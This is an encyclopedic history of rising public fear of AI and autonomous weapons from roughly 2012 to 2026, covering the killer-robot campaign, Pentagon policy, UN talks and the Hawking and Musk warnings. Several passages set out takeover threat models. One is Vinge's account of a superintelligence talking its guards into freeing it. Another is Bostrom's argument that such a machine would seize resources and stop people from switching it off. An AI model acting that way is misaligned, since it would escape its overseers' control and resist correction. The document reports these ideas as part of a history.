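# The rise of public fear of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons in the mid-2010s

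## Artificial intelligence and armed robots before 2014

Between about 2012 and 2018, the news began to report regularly on fears that armies would field weapons able to choose their own targets and that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control. Both fears were older, but in those years human rights organisations opened a campaign against "killer robots", the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to catastrophe, thousands of researchers signed open letters, and donors and governments started to fund work on the problem. Hawking and Musk may have created this concern, redirected an existing one, or only lent their names to one that was already growing. The answer depends on what people feared before 2014, and why.

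AI is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks that seem to require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Researchers founded the field in 1956, and its public reputation has risen and fallen several times since.

### Three fears

Press reports of the period often ran together three fears that have little in common beyond the word "AI".

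An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Even a simple weapon can meet this definition, such as a missile that circles over an area and dives at whatever emits a radar signal. Part of the worry is that a crude machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

Loss of control is the fear that AI systems will become so capable that humans can no longer direct or stop them. The extreme version concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, which no system in 2014 came close to doing. People who take this possibility seriously consider it an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

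People fear for their jobs because a machine that works as its buyer intended can replace them and force them to find another living. The machine doesn't have to be a weapon or a superintelligence.

Researchers who studied public attitudes to artificial intelligence distinguished between economics, warfare and loss of control. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, gave each a separate entry when he listed topics for a long-term programme at Stanford University (Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, also separated them when they paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times, but their labels overlapped. Their example of loss of control was Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, which is a military system. They listed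 "killer drones" under military applications without asking whether a human was flying the drone. A rise in the military label could therefore reflect ordinary drone strikes as easily as worry about autonomy.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

By 2012, the armed robot most familiar to newspaper readers was probably the Predator, an uncrewed American aircraft. The United States began firing missiles from Predators in Afghanistan in 2001, and over the following decade it also used armed drones in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The strikes provoked long arguments about civilian deaths and whether it was legal to kill people far from a recognised battlefield.

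Those arguments were about remotely piloted drones rather than autonomous weapons. A crew on the ground, often thousands of kilometres away, watches video from the drone's cameras, decides whom to attack and fires the missile. Software may keep the aircraft level or fly it between two points, but it does not pick the target. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. Autonomy therefore does not depend on whether anyone is on board, and even a gun on a crewed ship can be autonomous.

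The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Horvitz pointed out that weapon systems with varying degrees of autonomy had used AI methods for decades to advise commanders, navigate and aim. He left open which new kinds of systems rival powers might build under competitive pressure.

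The press presented drones as a step towards killer robots. In July 2009, the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* opened with a robot that could find a socket and recharge itself, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones, which humans still controlled but which came "close to a machine that can kill autonomously". A few paragraphs later, it discussed job losses and machines that design more intelligent machines. It gave readers no reason to separate these two fears from the fear of autonomous weapons.

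### Warnings from Turing to Asilomar

Mathematicians and computer scientists raised the possibility of humans losing control of machines long before armed drones came into use. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He also said that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this remark in a timeline of early ideas about the danger.

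I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described the mechanism behind most later warnings. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than humans can, since design is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good was hopeful. His first sentence states that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he raises the danger only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

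In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named human extinction as one possible result. He did not believe that anyone could confine such a machine, arguing that if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would in time come up with helpful advice that happened to set it free. He also did not believe that bans would hold, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument connects the fear of losing control of AI with the fear of autonomous weapons, since in both cases rivalry would push people to build what they would rather not have.

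Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a wider public with his warning in the magazine *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. Joy was alarmed that the products of all three could copy themselves, so that one robot might become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Like the people who made headlines in 2014, Joy was eminent in his field but did not work on AI.

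AI researchers as a body first took up the subject in 2008, when Horvitz was president of their main professional association, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He appointed a panel, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair, to examine what AAAI called the myths and potential realities of anxieties about AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich, who all later spoke publicly when the famous warnings came. After months of discussion by e-mail and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for splicing genes.

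Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The members wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and more work on nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. The group on long-term concerns also suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The report mentioned weapons only in passing, as one example of the high-stakes decisions that machines might one day make or advise on.

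The New York Times gave its readers a different impression of the panel. A month before the interim report was out, it ran the story on its front page under a headline about machines outsmarting man, and captioned a picture of the self-charging robot "Servant now, master later?" The article was fairer than its headline and caption, and reported that the researchers generally discounted superintelligence. It also reported their agreement that robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or soon would, a far stronger statement about weapons than anything in the interim report. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the members, complained in *The Singularity* (Computational Complexity, 2009) that the article read like bad science fiction. Most members were sceptical of superintelligence, but Fortnow also reported that one, David McAllester, thought machines would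 certainly out-think humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades.

The panel was formed in response to public worry about intelligent machines, which bears on the question of who started the fear. Horvitz told the newspaper that his field would sooner or later have had to make some statement because worried people were becoming more vocal. In the interim report, he and Selman described growing attention, expectation and concern among the general population, and mentioned a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity, Vinge's name for the moment when machines overtake us. They offered no measurements to support this impression. But the report came five years before Hawking and Musk spoke, and newspaper coverage of AI began to increase later in the year it appeared.

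### What changed in AI by 2014

The panel had reason to be calm in 2009, when AI researchers found the pace of progress a little disappointing. Over the next few years the technology improved in ways that outsiders could see.

In February 2011 Watson, a computer system that IBM had built to answer questions in ordinary English, beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz involving puns and general knowledge. Millions of viewers watched the win, which was more of a turning point for the public than for science because Watson combined many older techniques for searching and analysing text.

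The scientific turning point came in image recognition, with programs called neural networks. A neural network is made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections rather than by following rules that someone has written. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, but for long periods most researchers thought it a dead end. Larger collections of data and faster chips revived it under the name "deep learning". In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses allowed per picture, it failed on about 15 per cent of them, compared with about 26 per cent for the best rival. Within two years the large technology companies were competing to hire people who could build such networks.

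Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2008–09 AI researchers generally felt that AI's effects deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outsiders, were overblown. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of them had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This is one insider's summary, and he cited no survey to support it. If he was right, some experts had grown more concerned because of what they saw in their own laboratories, so the alarm that followed did not come only from celebrities.

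### The social amplification of risk

Researchers who study how societies react to danger have a theory that helps to answer such questions. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why an event that technical experts rate as minor can cause enormous public concern and expense. One of their examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, shows how the theory works.

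It begins with a signal, which is information that suggests a danger. At Three Mile Island, a reactor failed and released a little radioactivity, which Kasperson and colleagues judged would probably kill nobody.

People and institutions, known in the theory as "amplification stations", then pass the signal on. They include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and friends. Each station changes the message by leaving some things out and stressing others. During the accident, reporters relayed a claim that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days, which frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania.

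The public responds to what it thinks an event reveals. A train crash may kill dozens without changing anyone's view of trains, because people understand trains. A small accident in a technology that seems mysterious leads people to think that its managers do not understand it either and that worse will follow. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, wrote that events which people dread or poorly understand have the greatest potential for further effects, and that distrust of the institutions in charge adds to that potential.

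Those further effects, called ripple effects, are later consequences of a perceived danger, such as new funding, institutions or laws. The accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors around the world and more opposition to nuclear power. Some of these effects may have added to the physical danger, because operators shut reactors down and restarted them more often for safety checks, and stopping and starting are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

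Saying that the press amplified the fear of AI does not mean that the fear was unfounded, although the word "amplification" suggests exaggeration. Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. Their theory also covers signals that weaken as they spread, as with smoking or radon gas in houses, which kill many people but cause little public worry.

Two of their observations bear on the events of 2014 and 2015. A message from a prestigious source, such as a Nobel laureate, may command attention and seem credible, at least for a while, even when it contains little new information. Public disagreement among experts tends to increase worry about something people already fear, because it suggests that nobody understands the hazard. On that reasoning, an AI researcher who told the newspapers that Hawking was wrong might have added to the alarm.

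AI fits the theory awkwardly. Kasperson and colleagues defined a "risk event" as an occurrence in which the danger shows itself, such as an accident, a leak or a report of exposure. The mid-2010s had hardly any such events involving AI. No AI had escaped its makers' control, and the signals were mostly statements about the future. The theory can be stretched to cover this, since Kasperson and colleagues also listed scientific disputes and the resignation of officials among the events that can alarm people, and other scholars have since applied it to Twitter posts about AI. But it is then harder to judge whether the public reaction was too large or too small. For a reactor, one can compare the reaction with an engineer's estimate of the harm, but nobody had an agreed estimate for loss of control of AI.

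Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *The social amplification of risk framework* that some critics also object to the theory in general. These critics say that it cannot be tested and at most describes a scare after it has happened. Its defenders reply that a framework can organise evidence without predicting anything. The objection matters a good deal when asking what caused a fear, because the framework gives the same role to a famous physicist who starts a fear and one who repeats a fear that is already spreading. Only dates and measurements can distinguish the two.

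## The campaign against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons began before famous people supported it. On 19 November 2012, about eighteen months before Hawking's first widely reported warning about AI, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a policy on such weapons. Within a year, the members of an arms treaty had agreed to discuss them.

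Neither document can have prompted the other, because each took far longer than two days to write. Both responded to software taking over more of the steps between spotting a target and firing at it. Some of the Pentagon's advisers wanted this to happen faster. That summer, the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the new policy came out.

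### What the Pentagon required

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. It classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the target or group of targets, even when software finds and ranks possible targets, times the shot and steers the missile.

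Semi-autonomous weapons could use lethal force and needed only the ordinary approvals for new equipment. So could weapons that select targets under human supervision, but only to defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and they could never select humans as targets. The Phalanx gun meets these conditions. Autonomous systems could also jam enemy equipment or disrupt it in other non-lethal ways.

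Anything else, such as an uncrewed aircraft that hunts for enemy vehicles by itself, needed special permission. Two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops received it. They had to satisfy themselves that the design would minimise failures, that there were plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, and that it would break off an attack or request human input if it could not finish in the time its commander intended. The deputy secretary of defence could waive these requirements, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

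The directive therefore did not ban any weapon, although Human Rights Watch at first treated it as a temporary moratorium. Its central rule requires all such systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the appropriate level, and judgement need not mean a decision about each target. A commander who knows that only enemy radars are operating in an area, and sends in a weapon that destroys radars, has arguably exercised such judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard more strictly, as requiring that operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. But the directive's definitions require a means of intervening only for the "human-supervised" class.

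The Pentagon said it was worried about malfunction and hijacking. The directive lists coding errors, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure, and it uses "loss of control" to mean an unauthorised person taking over the weapon. It does not discuss machines becoming too advanced for humans to control.

It is hard to tell how much the special review restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. If nobody had proposed one, the American weapons that campaigners feared most were still not in formal development seven years after the campaign began.

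### From a report to a campaign

Academics had been calling for a ban since at least 2004, with little effect. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and the British group Article 36 called for an outright ban in April 2012. The political scientist Charli Carpenter recounted these efforts on the blog Duck of Minerva on the day Human Rights Watch published its report. She had earlier used autonomous weapons as her example of an issue that had failed to produce a campaign.

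Carpenter predicted that this would now change. From her research on arms campaigns, she had concluded that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) best explained which causes became prominent. Human Rights Watch had credibility, money and allies from its work against landmines and cluster bombs. In terms of social amplification theory, it was a powerful amplification station for a signal that weaker stations had been sending for years. Her prediction came true, but it is unclear whether Human Rights Watch's involvement was the cause. The controversy over drone strikes was at its height in 2012, and AI was visibly improving, so the report might have found a ready audience whoever had published it.

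Human Rights Watch wrote the 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*, with the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It sorted weapons by the human's role: "in the loop" if a person orders each attack, "on the loop" if the machine attacks but a person can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can override it. Carpenter thought this clarified the issue, because earlier critics had confused autonomous weapons with drones. In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) asked governments for a ban that would take effect before any army had the weapons.

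Diplomats took up the issue quickly, as the chronology in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* shows. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, demanding a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, brought the subject to the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns, an independent expert who advised the UN and could not bind states, asked for less than the campaign did. He called on each country to impose a national moratorium on its own work on these weapons.

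In November 2013 the 117 states then party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Campaigners liked the CCW because in 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before any army used them widely. The experts met in May 2014, the same month Hawking's first warning appeared in a British newspaper, but states had scheduled the meeting six months earlier.

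Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016, where governments could hear from lawyers, engineers and officers without committing themselves to anything. In December 2016, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met in November 2017 and could make recommendations only if no state objected. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) sets out the group's origins and later mandates.

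### The arguments for a ban and the replies

The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take precautions to protect them. Campaigners doubt that a machine can make these judgements. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* gives the example of telling a fighter with a bazooka from a civilian with a broom. Soldiers also may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that machines do not understand the contextual signals of this the way a human does.

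This argument depends on what machines can do, so it may weaken as they improve. A commenter named Mark, who supported a ban, made the point under Carpenter's post. He asked how Human Rights Watch could know that a robot would never read intentions well enough, and how well frightened soldiers read them. He added that the law requires armies to avoid civilian deaths that are excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, not to minimise civilian deaths. An autonomous weapon in a restricted setting might meet that standard, and might even kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, had been arguing for years that machines could behave better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger. He debated the question with the campaigner Noel Sharkey at the 2014 expert meeting.

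The argument from accountability depends less on the limits of current technology. A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but if an autonomous weapon kills one, the commander may not have intended or foreseen it, the programmer may have worked years earlier in another country, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic concluded in a 2015 report, covered by Common Dreams (2015), that makers and users could escape criminal punishment, and that civil suits would be "virtually impossible, at least in the United States". Governments reply that whoever orders the weapon's use remains responsible, and Directive 3000.09 does require those who authorise or operate such weapons to obey the law of war. But the user may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, and holding a commander responsible for an attack is straightforward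 only if the commander could have predicted it.

Others object that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurately it does so. Campaigners base the legal case for this objection on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases treaties don't cover. Mark thought the objection was one of the most powerful arguments against killer robots. He regretted that Human Rights Watch had put civilian protection first, which he expected to lead to codes of ethics instead of a treaty. Carpenter answered that experienced campaigners pick the argument most likely to move a particular audience, and that lawyers and armies listen to arguments about civilians.

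His prediction was a good one. At the treaty's 2021 review conference, the United States proposed a non-binding "code of conduct", while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, according to ABC News' *Nations renew talks on 'killer robots' as deal hopes narrow*. Some governments also said it was hard to separate autonomous weapons from the computer-aided targeting they already used. They feared that enemies would develop whatever they gave up, which was the same reason Vinge had expected bans on advanced AI to fail.

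Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and campaigners do not deny this. They disagree with the states that rely on existing law about whether its general duties are enough. A rule against disproportionate harm does not specify how long a weapon may search without supervision, or whether it may attack people at all. A new treaty could set these limits, which is why campaigners want one and states developing the weapons are reluctant.

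### Why campaigners said "killer robots"

The phrase "killer robots" fits in a headline and makes clear at once why someone might object, while "fully autonomous weapons" means little to people new to the subject. Carpenter had found that an issue's chances of reaching the political agenda often depend on how campaigners frame it, and this phrase was effective from the first day. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), a news agency story on the report, opened with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission from their human handlers", an unusually vivid introduction for an arms-control document.

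But the phrase "killer robots" brought to mind a walking metal soldier, when the weapons were more likely to be missiles, small aircraft or guns on fixed mounts. Diplomats avoided it and spoke of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Fourteen years later, News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) still explained that function, not appearance, defines such a weapon, and that many of them need no AI. The phrase could describe both Skynet and a gun that shoots down missiles, which also made it easier to confuse autonomous weapons with loss of control over AI.

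Human Rights Watch described killer robots as weapons that did not yet exist, and called systems such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor their "precursors". Under the Pentagon's definition, a Phalanx in automatic mode is already an autonomous weapon. Because the campaign used a narrower definition, it did not have to demand that navies give up their missile defences, which no navy would have done. But governments could then reply that it was too early to ban something nobody had built.

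### Weapons in service and weapons in prospect

Some weapons of the period chose their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, which several countries bought from the 1990s onwards, is a loitering munition, a missile that circles until it finds a radar to attack. It does so without an operator approving the individual target. But radars can be detected by their transmissions, and there are seldom many civilians near an air-defence radar.

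Sentry guns came closer to the public's idea of a killer robot because their targets were people. South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a gun whose cameras could detect intruders, near its border with the North, and Israel mounted remotely operated guns along the edge of Gaza. Officials said a person had to authorise each shot. Campaigners were worried by reports that the Korean gun also had an automatic mode. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since a change in software settings could turn a remote-controlled gun into an autonomous one.

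By the mid-2010s, armies had autonomous weapons for use against radars, missiles and other objects with a distinctive signature. People feared weapons that would instead pick out human beings in a town or a crowd, but there is no good evidence that any army was using those.

American military plans gave people reason to expect autonomous weapons. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced what became known as the Third Offset strategy, a search for technologies to offset the growing strength of China and Russia. The first offset had been nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second had been precision-guided weapons. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, made AI and autonomy central to the third. Work mostly talked about machines that would help people decide faster, and he said that humans would keep the decision to kill in nearly all cases. But he also warned that rivals might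 not show the same restraint.

In January 2016 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the name "Terminator conundrum" for the question of what happens when a machine that can inflict mortal harm is also equipped with artificial intelligence. The phrase appeared in a New York Times headline that October. In July 2017 Selva told a Senate committee that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He was one of the most senior officers in the United States, with good access to the facts and no interest in a ban, and his film reference shows that not all the dramatic language of the period came from campaigners or journalists. But he spoke more than three years after *Losing Humanity* appeared, so he too reinforced a concern that was already public.

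### Slaughterbots

AI researchers helped make the most widely seen piece of campaigning, a short film called *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with existential risks, made it with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and released it in November 2017, as the formal expert group held its first meeting in Geneva. Some of the people behind the film had already organised open letters against autonomous weapons.

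The film opens with a salesman on a stage showing off a drone that fits in his palm. It carries a camera, face-recognition software and a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. Later, unknown attackers release swarms of these drones, which kill members of the US Congress from one party and then students who have shared a political video. Russell appears at the end and says that the film shows the results of combining existing technologies. The film is about murder and terrorism more than war, and its drones work as intended. A weapon that reliably identifies its victims would avoid the mistakes that worried the Red Cross, but its accuracy would frighten people.

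Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, attacked the scenario in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* the following month. He accepted that someone could build a crude version of the drone, but not that governments would mass-produce it to kill civilians, that terrorists could obtain thousands of them, or that the rest of the world would fail to develop defences, some of which could be as simple as netting. Russell and his co-authors replied that armies would order small lethal drones in bulk for their own purposes, that mass-produced weapons always spread beyond armies, as rifles have, and that people could not live behind nets.

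The war in Ukraine has since supported part of each argument. Russia and Ukraine both make small explosive drones in enormous numbers, and soldiers have hung nets over roads to stop them. Ukrainian civilians have reported being hunted by drones as they shopped, according to WGCU, but people were still steering those drones remotely. In 2026, WGCU still described the film's central idea, a swarm instructed to kill everyone who fits a description, as possible only in theory.

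### The talks and US policy up to 2026

The talks in Geneva required consensus, so a few states could block the rest. By December 2021, forty countries had called for new law, but the Sixth Review Conference that month failed to open negotiations and agreed only to spend ten days in 2022 considering proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed the failure mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

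Pressure from outside the CCW grew in 2023, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. That November, CCW members told the expert group to formulate elements of a possible "instrument", a word that covers both binding treaties and voluntary guidelines. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to diplomats. The campaign counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

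On 29 October 2026 a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons won 163 votes in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* counted nine abstentions, among them China, which says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. Such resolutions indicate opinion but do not bind the states that oppose them.

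The Seventh Review Conference ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that states gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules but did not succeed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

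The mandate is stronger than the 2021 one because the group now has to draft something, but any state can still block the result in 2028. Countries that wanted to ban landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s and negotiated their own treaty outside the UN talks. Human Rights Watch has recommended doing the same for autonomous weapons, though the states furthest ahead with them would probably not join.

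The weapons changed while diplomats negotiated. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Alabama Public Radio reported more cautiously that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not on a large scale. Such assessments depend heavily on how autonomous weapons are defined, and the Red Cross's definition would also cover the Harpy.

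The US Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The revision kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that systems using AI must follow the department's AI ethical principles. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision changed "human operator" to "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, though the directive still defined an operator as a person.

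A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The department does not appear to have published a new text by early December. In June 2026 a Senate committee also approved a draft law that would require human judgement, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If passed, the law would prevent the Pentagon from dropping that standard by rewriting its own policy.

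Military doctrine has moved towards greater autonomy. The Pentagon's revised targeting guidance, which officers approved in April 2026, says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked about the guidance, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported both statements). The official was describing current practice, which is compatible with guidance about future war.

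The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) describes the command's task as building and sustaining "unmanned capabilities", a term that also covers drones with a human pilot on the ground.

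## The warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates

In April 2014, a few weeks before diplomats met in Geneva for their first expert talks on autonomous weapons, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published an article about the risks of AI. Over the next three years, Elon Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also warned about AI. Most of them were responding to questions, often in interviews about other subjects, and they talked mainly about losing control of AI and very little about weapons.

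### An article about a film

The article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on inside a computer. Hawking wrote the article with Stuart Russell, who later appeared in *Slaughterbots*, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post published it first, as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The Independent, a British newspaper, ran it on 1 May under a headline that began with Stephen Hawking's name, and mentioned "a group of leading scientists" only in the line below the headline.

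The four authors began with the benefits. They wrote that nobody could predict what people might achieve with AI's help, but that ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. They then described autonomous weapons as a near-term danger, job losses as a medium-term one, and machines that redesign themselves as a more distant one. They said an "explosive transition" to superhuman machines was possible, but gave no date or probability. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

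The article kept the three fears apart more carefully than most newspapers did. It made one mistake about weapons, stating that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty, when the UN's rapporteur, Christof Heyns, had asked only for national moratoriums. It called for research on the grounds that hardly anyone studied these questions seriously outside four non-profit institutes, which it named.

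### From the institutes to the famous

Three of the four authors had ties to those institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, as the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted when announcing the article. Tegmark had also just co-founded another of the four institutes, the Future of Life Institute. The Independent's notes on the authors listed their university posts, books and prizes but omitted these connections.

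The other two institutes were older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had developed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had been writing about superintelligent machines since about 2000. Both men had few readers outside a small circle.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, did much to widen that circle. He had read Yudkowsky's essays and given money to the Berkeley institute. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, describes how Tallinn set up the Cambridge centre in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies. In November 2012, the month Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the Sunday Times quoted Rees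 on threats to civilisation. British readers could therefore learn that Cambridge professors worried about AI and human survival well over a year before Hawking wrote about it.

Tegmark played a similar part among physicists and, later, among entrepreneurs. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* even reported that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to his initiative. That is plausible for the article Tegmark wrote with Hawking, but it doesn't fit most of the other warnings. Hawking was answering a BBC reporter, Gates was answering a stranger on the internet, and Musk was recommending a book by Bostrom. Tegmark's influence is easier to see in what prominent figures did afterwards, when his institute gave them open letters to sign and research to fund.

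### Bostrom's argument

The book was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It came out in July 2014, after the Hawking article and after Musk had first spoken about AI on television, so it cannot have started either man's concern. But Bostrom had been publishing parts of the argument for about a decade, and the book put them in one place. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is not the highest that is physically possible, and people may one day build a superintelligence.
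2. Such a machine could improve itself and set off the intelligence explosion that Good described, perhaps within months or even days.
3. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A very capable machine could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. The machine would therefore have reason to acquire materials and energy, and to prevent anyone from switching it off.
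5. People could not correct a machine that was far ahead of them, so they would have to give it the right goal beforehand.

Bostrom was less hopeful than Good because he thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about "calculating the decimals of pi" than one that values human welfare (quoted in Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). A machine built to calculate pi would look for matter and power to build computers. Daniel Dewey, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, compared its attitude toward us to ours toward ants when we put up a building on top of their colony.

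A kinder goal may not help if people word it badly. In one of Pasick's examples, a machine told to protect human life locks everyone in climate-controlled rooms where they cannot hurt themselves. Bostrom argues that a machine clever enough to outwit people might understand what they had meant and still have no reason to act on it, because its goal is the one they actually gave it.

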